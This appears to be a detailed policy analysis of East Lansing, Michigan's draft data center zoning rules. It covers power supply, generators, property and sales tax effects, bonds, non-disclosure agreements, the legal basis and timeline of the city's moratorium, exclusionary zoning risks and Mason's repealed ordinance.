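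The 10% figure seems high if it describes typical households. A family earning $70,000 would spend $7,000 a year on energy, more than five times the $1,261 a year that BWL charges for using 500 kilowatt-hours a month. The figure may cover only low-income households or include gasoline. It is also statewide, so the council should ask staff for its source and for East Lansing's numbers.

The 6% threshold is easier to apply. A household with an income of $25,000 already spends 5% of it on that BWL bill, not counting gas for heating. The largest increase in the table, $60 a year, would add 0.24 percentage points.

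### Can a zoning rule name the supplier?

The legal basis for requiring BWL power is uncertain. The choice of electricity company usually doesn't change how a site is used or how it affects neighbors and public services. If two utilities could serve a site equally well, a developer could argue that the city was regulating a purchase rather than land use.

The rule could also shut out data centers by accident. If BWL didn't have enough power for a project, or the two sides couldn't agree on a contract, the developer would have no other lawful supplier. Lansing, which owns BWL and which East Lansing can't influence, could then effectively veto a project, and that could lead to a complaint of exclusionary zoning.

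The rule would change little for many projects. BWL is already the main electric utility for East Lansing residents, and its contracts require its largest customers to buy all the power for their sites from BWL. The rule would matter mostly where a developer could use another utility or build its own power plant.

If another utility could serve the site, requiring the data center to use BWL would mean that any savings from spreading fixed costs went to BWL's customers, who include most of the residents near the data center. Those customers would also bear the risk of a bad contract. If Consumers Energy served the site instead, a data center large enough for the special terms would be subject to rules that the state regulator had reviewed.

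The strongest reason for the rule is to stop a data center from running gas turbines day and night, as the Vantage site in Virginia does. The city could do that more directly by banning on-site power plants as the main supply, because their noise and exhaust are clearly land use concerns. It could also require a letter from whichever utility serves the site, confirming that the utility has enough capacity and that the customer will pay for new equipment. The capacity requirement would fit the state's standard on public services, but the city attorney would need to check whether a permit can depend on the payment terms.

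### What about backup generators?

A rule requiring all power to come from BWL would need an exception for outages. East Lansing Info's account of the October proposals doesn't mention backup generators or limits on their emissions, although air pollution was among the concerns in the staff document.

Data centers commonly use diesel generators, whose exhaust contains soot and nitrogen oxides. At a typical 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, a 24-megawatt data center would burn about 1,700 gallons of diesel an hour during a full outage. Routine tests burn much less fuel, but they happen every year even without an outage.

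The ordinance could limit generators to outages and short tests, so an operator couldn't run them to avoid high electricity prices. The city could also ask large data centers to consider a second BWL connection, which would keep the power on if the main connection alone failed. Under the proposed extra-large rates, the standby charge for a 24-megawatt center would be about $53,000 a month.

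## What could the city gain, and what guarantees would it demand?

Property tax would probably be East Lansing's largest gain from a data center, and the amount would depend mainly on how Michigan taxes the computers inside. The workgroup wants developers to post bonds so the city doesn't have to pay to clean up after a failed project.

### The case for a data center

A data center can pay a lot of tax while adding few residents, cars or schoolchildren, so most of the money can go to other services. That would help a city with a budget deficit, especially one with a large university that pays no property tax. Nearby Mason collects $4.3 million a year in property taxes. A developer's proposal to invest at least $1 billion could more than double that, according to WKAR's *Mason data center proposal would more than double city's tax revenue* (2026). In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centers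 provide nearly half of the county's tax revenue, the Citizens Research Council of Michigan reported.

A data center on one of East Lansing's small parcels could still be valuable, because AI chips are expensive for the space they take up. A 1,200-megawatt data center in Texas needed about $40 billion of them, or $33 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 24-megawatt building would hold $800 million of AI chips, though ordinary servers would cost much less.

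Construction would bring most of the other economic activity. It usually takes 12 to 24 months, and a large project can have over 1,000 workers on site at its peak. Some earn up to 30% more than usual because developers are in a hurry. But Michigan is short of electricians and other skilled workers, so a data center can delay apartment buildings and hospitals or make them more expensive.

Data centers employ few people once they are built. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan found that small and medium-sized data centers typically have 10 to 50 workers on site, and that even the largest usually have fewer than 100. The Switch data center near Grand Rapids reported 26 jobs in 2023, with average pay of $58,000, before a major expansion. East Lansing has an income tax of 1% for residents and 0.5% for people who only work there. Thirty workers earning $75,000 each would pay at most about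 $22,500 a year in city income tax.

These findings come from a June 2026 report by the research group, which News From The States describes as privately funded and nonpartisan. Carolee Kvoriak of Consumers Energy chairs the group's board, which also has members from DTE Energy and the transmission company ITC. Utilities can profit from serving data centers, so the report's reassuring conclusions about electricity deserve some caution. Its low jobs estimate is more persuasive because it doesn't help the utilities' case.

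The report concluded that attracting data centers is a poor strategy for long-term economic growth, but that host communities may gain substantially from property taxes and negotiated benefits. It also warned that blocking colocation centers could hold back local businesses that want to rent space in them. That risk is a good reason for East Lansing to set looser rules for its smallest size class.

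### How much property tax would the city collect?

Michigan sets property tax rates in mills. One mill is $1 of tax per $1,000 of taxable value, which normally starts at half of what the property is worth. Suppose a data center has a $50 million building and $250 million of equipment, and the city's rate is a round 10 mills.

The equipment loses taxable value quickly. For 2026, the state values most data center equipment at 60% of its original cost in the first year and 8% when it is seven years old, according to the University of Michigan guide. The table shows what the city would collect in a year, assuming the building keeps its value.

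| Situation | City property tax |
|---|---|
| New equipment, full tax rate | $1,000,000 |
| New equipment, half-rate tax break | $500,000 |
| Seven-year-old equipment, full tax rate | $350,000 |
| Equipment exempt from tax | $250,000 |

Owners replace servers every few years, which pushes the value back up, so the city's income would rise and fall with the owner's purchases. Van Buren Township, near Detroit, expects a planned Google data center to generate $6.3 million to $12.7 million a year for all local taxing bodies, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026). The township would get an average of $1.8 million a year, about a fifth of the total, and most of the rest would go to other bodies such as schools and the county.

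The last row of the table matters because sources disagree about whether equipment is taxable. In its June report, the research group expected AI chips to qualify for an exemption for manufacturing equipment, but in its September brief it treated them as taxable. The University of Michigan guide also treated them as taxable, noting that the State Tax Commission lists data centers as a commercial use.

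The September view is probably right. The request for a local tax break on the Oracle and OpenAI project in Saline Township covered $43 billion of property, nearly all of which must be equipment, and it would make little sense if equipment were already exempt. But the June report linked the exemption to industrially zoned land, the only land where East Lansing's workgroup would allow data centers. The council should get the city assessor's opinion before it counts on the money.

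Tax revenue forecasts vary widely even when the equipment is taxed. For the Saline Township project at half the normal rate, Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* gave an average of $147 million a year for all taxing bodies, while the Citizens Research Council of Michigan estimated nearly $50 million. The Council cut the $43 billion by 40% to allow for aging equipment, but the same cut would only reduce Bridge Michigan's figure to $88 million, so the two estimates must differ in other ways.

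### What does the state's tax exemption require?

Michigan normally charges a 6% sales tax, and a matching use tax on goods that buyers bring in from elsewhere. Data centers can get an exemption from both for equipment such as servers, batteries and generators. The University of Michigan guide describes two versions of the exemption.

| | "Qualified" data center | "Enterprise" data center |
|---|---|---|
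| Main condition | At least 75% of revenue from unaffiliated tenants | At least $250 million of equipment |
| Jobs | 1,000 across the state by 2026 | 30 at each site, at 150% of the regional median wage |
| Clean energy | No requirement | 90% of the electricity used |
| Building and water | No requirement | Green building certificate within three years; municipal water |
| Procedure | Buyer gives the seller a form; the state may audit it later | State certificate before buying; no new certificates after 2029 |

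The exemptions run until 2050, or 2065 for data centers on brownfields, which are previously developed and often contaminated sites.

A developer in East Lansing could reach the $250 million threshold with a fairly small building, because at the Texas price that sum buys chips for about 7.5 megawatts. The exemption would save the developer $15 million on the equipment.

The jobs condition would be harder to meet. A small data center may not need 30 workers, and the required wage is about $75,000 a year, near the top of the usual range for technicians and guards. A developer that rents space to tenants could use the "qualified" version instead, which sets no minimum for each site.

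The clean energy condition could conflict with the workgroup's proposal that data centers buy their power from BWL. BWL has so little renewable power of its own that it would probably have to arrange a special supply for the customer. The meaning of the 90% rule is also disputed, and several organizations have asked the state to apply it from the day a data center opens rather than later.

If the state revokes an enterprise certificate, the owner has to repay the exempted taxes to the state, or half of them if the revocation comes ten years after certification.

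The exemption can be expensive for Michigan. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan estimated that the Saline Township project could involve $55 billion of investment, on which the 6% tax would be $3.3 billion. But if the project would have gone to another state without the exemption, Michigan lost nothing by granting it. The Council thought it virtually certain that at least some projects, including the one in Saline Township, would have gone elsewhere.

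East Lansing would lose little directly, because it has no sales tax of its own. It would still collect property taxes, income taxes and permit fees.

The city could give up some of the property tax. Under a separate program, a Michigan city can halve the rate on a new industrial facility for up to 12 years, which also reduces what the county and local schools receive. The research group advised caution because large developers can afford the full rate and care more about land and a strong power connection. A company that took such a break would keep its enterprise exemption only if every affected local government approved the break.

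### Could the city insist on community benefits?

In Saline Township, the developer agreed to pay $8 million to fire departments, $2 million to preserve farmland and $2 million into a community fund. It made these promises in a settlement after suing the township.

A city can't simply demand similar payments in return for a zoning approval. According to the University of Michigan guide, such promises are easier to enforce when the developer makes them in exchange for a public subsidy, such as a property tax break. East Lansing would then have to give up some tax revenue to secure the benefits Singh had in mind. A developer could also volunteer commitments as part of a rezoning, but the existing industrial parcels don't need rezoning.

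A data center could bring the city benefits besides money. In Wisconsin, Microsoft's data center investments came with an AI lab at a university and a program to train more than 1,000 students in five years. East Lansing could ask for something similar with MSU.

Any deal that includes a tax break should state the break's maximum value. Saline Township's settlement committed it to supporting a tax break. In July 2026 the township board approved one covering $4.8 billion of property, about a ninth of what the company wanted, and added a clause allowing the township to reclaim the tax if the project closed early. Days later, the board unanimously raised the amount of property covered to $43 billion after its lawyer advised that the settlement required it, according to WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026).

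### How would a property tax guarantee work?

East Lansing Info reported that the planning staff's May document included the idea of requiring property tax guarantees. The idea probably came from the University of Michigan guide, whose recommendations closely match the staff's list.

A guarantee sets a minimum yearly payment. In the example above, the developer might guarantee $600,000 a year. In the first year, it would simply pay its $1 million tax bill. If the bill fell to $350,000 as the equipment aged, the developer would pay another $250,000 to reach the minimum. The developers of a solar project in Dickinson County, in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, gave local governments this kind of guarantee.

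The guide says to *request* a guarantee, but East Lansing Info's account of the staff document says to *require* one. This matters because conditions on a special use permit must relate to the standards in the zoning ordinance, and a minimum tax payment has little to do with how a building affects its neighbors. A separate agreement, perhaps linked to a tax break, would be safer.

A guarantee is also worth little if the company that made it runs out of money, and that company may be a new subsidiary. The Saline Township site belongs to one that its parent set up in Delaware in July 2025, around the time of the rezoning request. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan recommends getting the parent company to guarantee such agreements too.

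### What would the bonds pay for?

The workgroup recommends that every applicant submit a decommissioning plan explaining how the owner would close the data center and clear the site. East Lansing Info reported in October that construction, landscaping and decommissioning bonds would back the developer's obligations.

A construction bond typically pays to finish required work, or to make the site safe, if the developer stops halfway. A landscaping bond pays for missing or dead plants, which could matter if trees are supposed to hide the generators. The decommissioning bond would have to last much longer, until someone has cleared the site.

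The developer buys a bond from a surety company, usually an insurer, for a regular fee. If the owner abandons the data center, the city sends the surety a claim showing that the owner has broken the plan. The surety investigates, then either hires a contractor or pays the city's costs up to the bond's limit. Afterward it tries to recover the money from the owner. The city can therefore get paid even if the owner is bankrupt, as long as the bond is in force.

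Alternatively, the city could accept a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay when the city presents certain documents. This is usually faster than making a claim against a surety.

The bond's limit has to rise with the cost of clearing the site. If that cost is $2 million today and grows 3% a year, it will reach $3.6 million in 20 years, and a fixed $2 million bond would leave the city $1.6 million short. Saline Township's agreement calls for a decommissioning bond of up to $10 million, and the township's engineer can raise it every two years. East Lansing could do the same and require the owner to replace any bond before it expires.

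The ordinance also has to define when a data center counts as closed. In Saline Township, the developer must restore the site only after it has been vacant for more than five years. East Lansing has only eight industrial parcels, so that is a long time to leave one idle. The city could use a shorter period, such as one year, and count a building with hardly any working servers as vacant even if it still has power.

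Full demolition may not be necessary. A new owner could turn an empty building into a warehouse once the fuel tanks, batteries and cooling chemicals were gone. The plan could allow this, with a bond large enough to pay for demolition if no new user appeared.

State zoning law lets a city require a bond to cover the cost of "improvements" to a site. Landscaping clearly qualifies, but the city attorney should check whether removing a building decades later does too. The University of Michigan guide says financial guarantees for decommissioning are increasingly common for industrial facilities.

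### Should officials sign non-disclosure agreements?

The workgroup's proposed limits on non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) would cover those between applicants and East Lansing's elected or appointed officials, staff and contractors.

East Lansing Info linked the proposal to Saline, which it said had used NDAs to move data center projects along quickly in secret, but it didn't identify who signed them. The Oracle and OpenAI project is in Saline Township, which has a separate government from the city of Saline. A photo in Michigan Public's *Data centers poised to push up energy costs, challenge MI's climate goals* (2026) shows people protesting against the project in the city with a sign reading "No Secret Deals". The Detroit City Planning Commission (2026) also listed NDAs signed by local officials among the transparency concerns about data centers in Michigan.

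Limits on NDAs would not have prevented the most important step in Saline Township, the settlement of the developer's lawsuit. They would be more useful early on, when a company is looking for land. In March, staff agreed to report informal inquiries to the council, but a planner who had signed a broad NDA might be unable to do so.

The Citizens Research Council of Michigan makes a reasonable case for allowing some secrecy. Companies in many industries use NDAs to keep their plans from competitors while they compare sites, and most of those conversations never lead to a project. A city that refuses all NDAs might never hear from some developers. But Microsoft has pledged to stop using NDAs with local governments for data centers, which suggests that developers can manage without them.

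The workgroup is waiting for the city attorney to say what is legal, and the answer may differ for each group the rule would cover. The city can instruct its own employees and add terms to its contractors' contracts. Restricting elected officials may require an ethics ordinance. Applicants are the hardest to restrict through zoning, because a company's confidentiality agreements have no obvious connection to how it uses land.

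The attorney also has to consider the state's public records law. An NDA can't cancel the city's duty to release public records, but the law lets a city withhold some trade secrets that companies share in confidence. A complete ban on confidentiality could make companies less willing to give the city details it needs, such as how they plan to cool their servers.

A narrower rule could let staff protect specific trade secrets but forbid them to withhold from the council a developer's identity or a project's size and expected water and power use. Any NDA could expire when the company files an application. The council could put this rule in an ethics policy and in the city's contracts without waiting for the zoning ordinance.

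## How does a temporary pause become permanent law in Michigan?

The workgroup's zoning proposals need two public hearings, a council vote and publication to become law. The council would have to receive a draft by about 19 January 2027 for the rules to be in force when the moratorium ends on 17 March. Until the rules take effect, the city is relying on a power to pause development that no Michigan statute states explicitly.

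### Where does the power to pause come from?

Michigan law neither expressly authorizes cities to adopt a moratorium nor sets a procedure for doing so, according to Michigan State University Extension's *A zoning moratorium should only be done with caution*. Cities instead rely on their police power (their general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare) and on court decisions that have accepted temporary pauses. Michigan State University Extension adds that section 201 of the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act may imply the authority, because it lets communities regulate land development for the same purposes.

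The law firm Dalton & Tomich (2026) points to another section of the act, which allows interim zoning for communities preparing their first zoning ordinance, but East Lansing already has one.

A city with only implied authority to impose a moratorium has to show that it used that power reasonably. Michigan State University Extension advises that a moratorium should respond to a direct threat to public health, safety or welfare, cover a narrow subject, and have fixed start and end dates. The text should include findings of fact that show the threat exists. East Lansing's March agenda item partly did this by listing the kinds of harm that the zoning code failed to address, but a court would also want evidence that the harm was likely.

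A moratorium's length matters because landowners lose options while it lasts. In a 2005 case from Van Buren Township, a federal appeals court accepted a 182-day moratorium. Michigan State University Extension suggests a limit of six months, possibly with one extension of up to six months based on newly stated facts. In a separate guide, it warns that courts will probably be skeptical of anything over a year. East Lansing's initial 184-day moratorium and 181-day extension total 365 days, so the city has already used all the time this advice allows.

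A longer pause can be lawful. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not in itself a "taking", a seizure of property rights for which the government must pay. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who works with Michigan municipalities, said that six months to a year can be a tight timeline for writing data center rules, but that courts have generally accepted pauses of that length. A pause must be reasonable, and what counts as reasonable depends on how much research the city needs to do, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking*.

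Visible progress on new rules is the best evidence that a city needs the time a moratorium gives it. East Lansing can show a judge the workgroup's report, the professors' comments on draft wording and the October preview. Its record is weakest in the spring, when the workgroup took more than eight weeks to begin regular meetings. That delay would be easy to excuse if the city finished the rules by March 2027, but harder if it were asking for more time.

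### Does it matter whether the council passed a resolution or an ordinance?

A council can pause development by passing a resolution, which records a decision and can take effect the same night. An ordinance is a local law and takes longer to pass, especially if it changes the zoning rules. The difference matters because Michigan courts follow the doctrine of legislative equivalency, under which only another ordinance can amend, repeal or suspend an ordinance.

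A wind farm dispute in Ellington Township, in Michigan's Thumb region, shows what can go wrong. The township adopted a 120-day moratorium on wind projects in 2016, and its planning commission eventually recommended no changes to the rules. The company Tuscola Wind III then applied for a permit and put $65,000 in escrow to pay the township's consultants. That November, voters elected four new members to the five-member board, which soon passed a second moratorium by resolution, this time for 12 months with an option to renew.

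In *Tuscola Wind III, LLC v. Ellington Township et al* (2018), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan declared the township's second moratorium void. The township argued that it had only paused permits, without changing the zoning ordinance. The judge disagreed because the moratorium stopped the township from considering wind applications, which the ordinance required it to do. That was a change in zoning, so the township should have followed the Zoning Enabling Act's procedures. Even if the pause had not counted as zoning, the township could not suspend an ordinance by resolution.

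A state appeals court had reached the opposite result in 2009. Orion Township had paused new development in one area by resolution for 120 days and then for another 180. The court accepted the pause because it lasted less than a year, only deferred decisions, and let applicants ask for a waiver. Ellington Township's second pause had no waiver and had lasted more than a year by the time a court ruled on it.

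Neither decision settles the matter, so a cautious city would still prefer an ordinance. The Orion opinion is unpublished and doesn't bind other Michigan courts, and the federal judge in the Ellington case was predicting how the Michigan Supreme Court would rule.

Kalamazoo's commission, the equivalent of a city council, used both forms. On 17 August 2026 it unanimously passed a one-year resolution covering data centers, cryptocurrency mining and battery storage, according to Watershed Voice's *Kalamazoo City Commission passes one-year data center moratorium* (2026). A cannabis company was marketing its building as a possible data center, but nobody had filed an application.

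Kalamazoo then began writing the same pause into its zoning code. The planning commission held a hearing in early September (Dunmire, 2026, *Kalamazoo works to add data center moratorium to zoning code*). Later that month, the city commission scheduled its own hearing for its next meeting. Assistant City Planner Bobby Durkee said the August action was "just a resolution" and that the zoning change would make the pause enforceable under the city's code and the state act (McNeill, 2026, *Kalamazoo city commission approves data center moratorium*).

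The resolution protected Kalamazoo at once, and the slower process would give it a stronger defense later. Ypsilanti did something similar in March, when its council passed a 60-day emergency ordinance and a 365-day resolution on the same night. The ordinance put the city in a stronger position if a developer sued, according to WEMU's *City of Ypsilanti passes data center moratorium* (2026).

News reports of East Lansing's votes don't specify which legal form the council used for the moratorium. The dates suggest a resolution, because the original six months ran from the day of the vote. A zoning amendment would have needed a Planning Commission hearing first and taken effect at least a week after publication. An emergency ordinance like Ypsilanti's is also possible. The council should ask the city attorney which form it used, because a resolution could be challenged with the argument that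 succeeded against Ellington Township.

East Lansing could reasonably answer that its pause may not have suspended anything, because its ordinance doesn't mention data centers, whereas Ellington's expressly allowed wind projects with a permit. That answer would be weaker against a developer whose building arguably fits a use the ordinance already covers, such as a research lab.

A waiver process would also help. Pittsfield Township, near Ann Arbor, considered a 180-day resolution that would let applicants petition the board for an exception, according to The Saline Post's *Pittsfield Township Considers Moratorium on the Approval Data Centers*. News coverage of East Lansing's pause mentions no formal way for developers to request an exception.

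In practice, a lawsuit over the pause alone may achieve little. The Ellington ruling came nearly a year after the company sued, so a case filed against East Lansing in December 2026 could easily outlast the pause. The company also won only the right to have the township consider its application under the existing ordinance, not a permit. Still, lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise developers that a Michigan moratorium "is not necessarily a dead end".

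### Why can't the city just ban data centers?

The Zoning Enabling Act limits exclusionary zoning. A developer challenging a ban would have to show two things:

- The city's zoning ordinance, or one of its zoning decisions, has the effect of totally prohibiting data centers in East Lansing.
- There is a "demonstrated need" for data centers in the city or the surrounding area.

The city could still defend the ban by showing that it has no location where a data center would be appropriate. (The act also allows bans on unlawful uses, but data centers are lawful.)

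The first condition would be easy for a developer to meet if the city banned data centers, and it might be easy now. Bartley's statement in May that there was "essentially nowhere" to put a data center would be useful evidence.

Need is harder to prove. A developer could cite the inquiries East Lansing has received and The Gander's count of 30 or more AI-related projects built or planned in Michigan. The city could reply that these show that companies want to build data centers, not that the area lacks them. Testimony from a hospital or local business that couldn't find server space nearby would be more convincing.

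East Lansing could also argue that it is a built-up college town with no suitable site. Michael Homier, another lawyer who advises municipalities, told Michigan Public that some communities may lack the land or resources. But that argument would be awkward now that the city's own workgroup has recommended two zones for data centers and Bartley has said industrial locations "make the most sense".

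Saline Township shows why communities take the risk seriously. The developer, Related Digital, asked the township to rezone land for industry and research, hoping that a data center would count as an industrial use. The planning commission and the township board both refused because the rezoning conflicted with the master plan (also called a comprehensive plan). Related Digital sued, alleging exclusionary zoning, and the township settled, so no court decided whether the refusal was unlawful. The Michigan Townships Association's *Data Center Zoning Consideration* (2026) draws the lesson that "'rural character' and the master plan will not save you" and that communities should adopt an ordinance for data centers.

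Officials elsewhere have reached the same conclusion about bans. When a Kalamazoo commissioner suggested one, City Attorney Aaron Leal said it would violate the act (McNeill, *Kalamazoo city commission sends data center moratorium to planning commission*, 2026). Ypsilanti council member Patrick McLean complained that the state had "straightjacketed its cities" (WEMU, *Emergency data center moratorium one step closer to passage*, 2026).

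These limits make regulating data centers safer for East Lansing than banning them. If the city allows data centers somewhere under set conditions, a developer can't win a legal challenge just by showing that the ordinance excludes them. The developer would have to prove that the conditions effectively prohibit them.

### Could strict rules amount to a ban?

Zoning limits could amount to a ban under the act because it applies to the effect of an ordinance. If East Lansing allowed data centers on its eight industrial parcels but set limits that no building there could meet, a developer could argue that the city had banned data centers while appearing to allow them.

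Each of the workgroup's proposals might survive a court challenge on its own, but they are harder to defend in combination. A quiet cooling system may need more space than a small lot has, and the required utility may not have enough power for the project.

The city would probably reply that the act forbids only a total prohibition. A small data center on one of the existing parcels would be enough to show that East Lansing allows the use. A company that wanted a larger site could ask for rezoning.

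A developer could answer that a hyperscale center is a different land use from a small server building. The workgroup's size classes would give this argument some support, since the ordinance would permit buildings of up to 500,000 square feet in zones with almost no room for them. The city could reply that the classes are only sizes of the same use, as a corner shop and a supermarket are both stores. The city's position seems stronger, but the act doesn't define how broad a "land use" is.

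The option to request a rezoning is also an incomplete defense, because the council has wide freedom to refuse. The act limits zoning decisions as well as ordinances, so if the existing parcels were unusable and the council refused every rezoning, a court might treat the refusals as part of the exclusion.

The city can prepare for this before it votes. Staff could take one privately owned parcel and sketch a data center that meets every proposed rule, with room for cooling equipment, generators and parking, then check the noise at the property line and ask BWL about power. If the design works, the city has evidence that the rules leave a real opportunity to build. If it doesn't, the council can find out which rule is the problem while it is still easy to change.

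A developer could also challenge individual rules as arbitrary. According to Michigan State University Extension, a zoning rule must relate directly to a legitimate public purpose and go no further than necessary. The night noise limit would therefore be easier to defend near homes than near an empty workshop.

A claim that the rules amount to a taking would probably fail. The owner of an industrial parcel could still use it for a repair shop, a laboratory or whatever else its zone allows, so the land would keep some economic value.

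### From draft to law

The council starts the formal process by receiving, or "introducing", a draft ordinance. According to East Lansing Info, the draft must then go through public hearings at the Planning Commission and the council. Under the Zoning Enabling Act, the city must publish a newspaper notice at least 15 days before the commission's hearing. People who live near the eight parcels might not get a notice by mail, because the act's mailing requirement doesn't apply to a general change in the zoning text.

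After its hearing, the commission sends the council a recommendation and a summary of the comments. The council can adopt the draft, change it, reject it or send it back for more work. Adoption ordinarily takes three of the five votes. The city then has 15 days to publish a notice of adoption, and the ordinance takes effect seven days after publication, unless the council sets a later date.

The table counts back from the end of the pause, assuming 15 days' notice for each hearing, a week to publish the adopted ordinance, and the usual meeting schedule. Past dates suggest that the council's regular meetings fall on the first and third Tuesdays of the month, and the commission's on the second and fourth Wednesdays.

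| Step | Latest date in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Council receives the draft | 19 January |
| City publishes notice of the commission's hearing | 26 January |
| Planning Commission holds its hearing and makes a recommendation | 10 February |
| City publishes notice of the council's hearing | 15 February |
| Council holds its hearing and votes | 2 March |
| City publishes the adopted ordinance | 9 March |
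| Rules take effect | 17 March |

A draft introduced on 17 November would have had nine weeks to spare, but one introduced on 5 January would have two, which a single postponement could use up. For example, if the commission waited until 24 February to make its recommendation, the council could vote on 2 March only if it had already published notice of its own hearing.

Special meetings and overlapping notices could shorten the legal minimum to about four weeks. After a year of consultation, that schedule would leave almost no time to act on what residents said at the hearings.

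The latest news of the draft is from late October, and it is unconfirmed whether the council received it on 17 November. Bartley thought a later date was more likely.

Opponents could delay the rules even after the council votes. Mason residents petitioned for a referendum on their city's ordinance, and East Lansing residents may be able to do the same, depending on their city charter. Landowners might also be able to use the protest procedure that can require four council votes for a rezoning. It applies to zoning amendments in cities, but the city attorney should check whether it covers a text amendment that affects so few parcels.

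### What if the pause ends first?

The existing zoning ordinance, which has no limits written for data centers, would govern any application the city received after the pause ended.

A short gap would probably do little harm. Michigan courts generally let a city apply new zoning to a project until the developer has a permit and has begun substantial construction. A company that applied on 18 March would need a site plan review first, and the city could adopt its rules during the review. Deliberately delaying the application would be risky, though, because the developer could accuse the city of bad faith.

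A gap of many months would be more serious because a developer with one of the industrial parcels could persuade the city, or a court, that its data center fits an existing permitted use, and could start building before the new rules took effect. Once the data center was operating lawfully, the city couldn't set a deadline for removing it, according to Michigan State University Extension.

The gap would also be a good time for a developer to bring an exclusionary zoning case, because the city would have neither a pause nor a zone that clearly allows data centers. A refused rezoning would look much like the one in Saline Township. In Ellington Township, Tuscola Wind III applied during the roughly three-month gap between the two moratoria, so the township had to consider the application under the old ordinance.

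The council could try to extend the pause again. No statute sets a maximum, but another extension would take it past a year, and the city would need a better reason than it had in August. The need to consult experts would sound weak by then. The city would have a much stronger case if a draft were already in hearings and a vote were scheduled for April. The extension should last only as long as those remaining steps require.

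Ypsilanti is a model for a short extension. On 1 September 2026, its council gave preliminary approval to another 60-day emergency moratorium to give the council and planning commission time to finish their zoning update, according to The Eastern Echo's *Ypsilanti City Council continues data center moratorium discussion* (2026). The 365-day resolution from March still had about six months left, which suggests that officials didn't want to depend on it alone.

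The strongest way to extend the moratorium is to write the extension into the zoning ordinance, but East Lansing can't leave that until the last minute because it would take the same notices and hearings as the data center rules themselves. The city could put a 60-day backup extension on the same schedule as the rules, with a commission hearing by 10 February. On 2 March, the council could then adopt the extension if the rules weren't ready, or drop it if they were. Without a backup, the council would have to rely on a resolution or, if its charter allows one, an emergency ordinance.

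### Could the state change the position?

In February, a bipartisan group of state lawmakers introduced bills that would stop data center approvals across Michigan until 1 April 2027, two weeks after East Lansing's moratorium ends. State Representative Jennifer Wortz argued that townships needed "more time to examine these challenges" before taking on hyperscale projects, according to the Detroit City Planning Commission. State senators have separately proposed a one-year statewide moratorium, Michigan Public reported in June. Other Senate bills would set stricter requirements for data center projects.

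None of these proposals appears to have become law. Kalamazoo and Ypsilanti were still working on their own pauses in September, which a statewide pause would have made largely unnecessary. Michigan's two-year legislative session ends in December 2026, and supporters of any bill that hasn't passed by then would have to reintroduce it in the new legislature in January.

Even a bill that passed in December might come too late for East Lansing. Michigan laws normally take effect 90 days after the session ends, unless two-thirds of the members in each chamber vote for immediate effect. Without that vote, the law would take effect in late March or early April. East Lansing's pause would already have ended, and the statewide pause in the February bills would begin shortly before it was due to end.

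A one-year statewide moratorium with immediate effect would help the city much more. It would relieve most of the pressure of the March deadline, and a developer could no longer defeat the pause by showing that the council had used the wrong procedure. The city would still need its own rules for when the state pause ended.

The bills with stricter requirements could have a more lasting effect. According to Michigan State University Extension, a local zoning rule is invalid if it directly conflicts with state law or if the state has taken sole control of regulating the subject. For example, if the state limited data center noise to 50 dBA at night but let cities set stricter limits, East Lansing could keep its limit of 45 dBA. If the state required the same limit everywhere, the city would have to change its ordinance.

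## Have similar pauses nearby led to lasting rules?

No pause near East Lansing is known to have produced lasting zoning rules for data centers. Mason got furthest, adopting rules in February 2026, but it repealed them six weeks later. Lansing's pause is still in effect, and Meridian Township's was due to expire in November.

### How did Mason lose its rules?

Mason started writing rules in late 2025, when it had no data center project to consider. Mayor Russell Whipple had seen companies come to nearby townships wanting to buy 1,000 acres. He thought the townships were "caught flat-footed" because their ordinances gave them little leverage, WKAR reported that November. Mason's solution was a new zoning district, M-3, with standards for noise, building height, water use and site appearance.

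Some residents distrusted the process before the council voted. At a packed hearing, the Planning Commission rejected the draft and opponents applauded, but the commissioners reversed their decision and recommended it after many of them had gone home, according to WKAR's *Residents fume as Mason pushes ahead with data center regulations*. One woman who stayed to the end said it seemed "almost cheated".

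In January 2026, Mason's city council voted 4–2 to advance the new district and adopt a moratorium until mid-March, according to WKAR's *Mason City Council advances data center regulations after heated meeting*. The moratorium would end sooner if the council adopted the rules. It did so 5–2 on 2 February, so the pause lasted four weeks at most.

The council made some changes in response to public comments, such as requiring developers to estimate their water use and show that the grid had enough capacity for them. But Councilmember Jerry Schaffer, who voted against the ordinance, spent nearly an hour proposing more than two dozen other amendments. Only one passed, and it raised the height of a berm, a bank of earth that screens a site from view.

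Opponents then petitioned for a referendum. They needed 600 valid signatures and submitted 755, according to *Mason Repeals Its M-3 Data Center Ordinance* (2026), an article by Baldori Law, which represented the organizers. The city formally received the petition on 2 March, which suspended the ordinance.

In an interview with WKAR, *Mason mayor blames outsiders to city for pushback on data center regulations*, Whipple argued that the opponents had misunderstood the council's action, because setting regulations "is not the same as the approval of a development project". He also pointed out that the ordinance required data centers to do things no other development in Mason had to do, such as reach agreements with the city on the quantity and price of water.

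He was right that the ordinance did not approve any building. City staff had warned that rejecting it would not keep data centers out, because the older industrial rules would still apply. But the ordinance allowed data centers by right, so once it passed, the council would have no discretion over projects that met its rules. Resident Megan Short called this "the most critical flaw" in the ordinance, according to WKAR's *Effort to hold referendum on Mason data center ordinance* (2026).

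Residents also had some reason to see the rules as an invitation to data centers. Whipple said Mason needed economic development and was open to data centers as a way to expand its tax base without raising taxes. People had already asked city staff about water and sewer service for a data center or another large development.

Whipple blamed most of the hostility on people from outside the city. Many speakers at the meetings did live elsewhere, but about half of the more than 100 people who sent written comments lived in Mason. The valid petition signatures presumably came from city voters too, since the referendum was on a city ordinance.

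On 16 March the council voted 4–2 to repeal the ordinance. Whipple supported the repeal because the council could then pass a new version at any time, whereas keeping the suspended one would have prevented it from acting until a public vote. Schaffer had voted against the ordinance but opposed its repeal because he wanted to strengthen it. "We're in chaos," Whipple said, according to FOX 47 News' *Mason City Council Votes to Repeal Data Center Ordinance* (2026).

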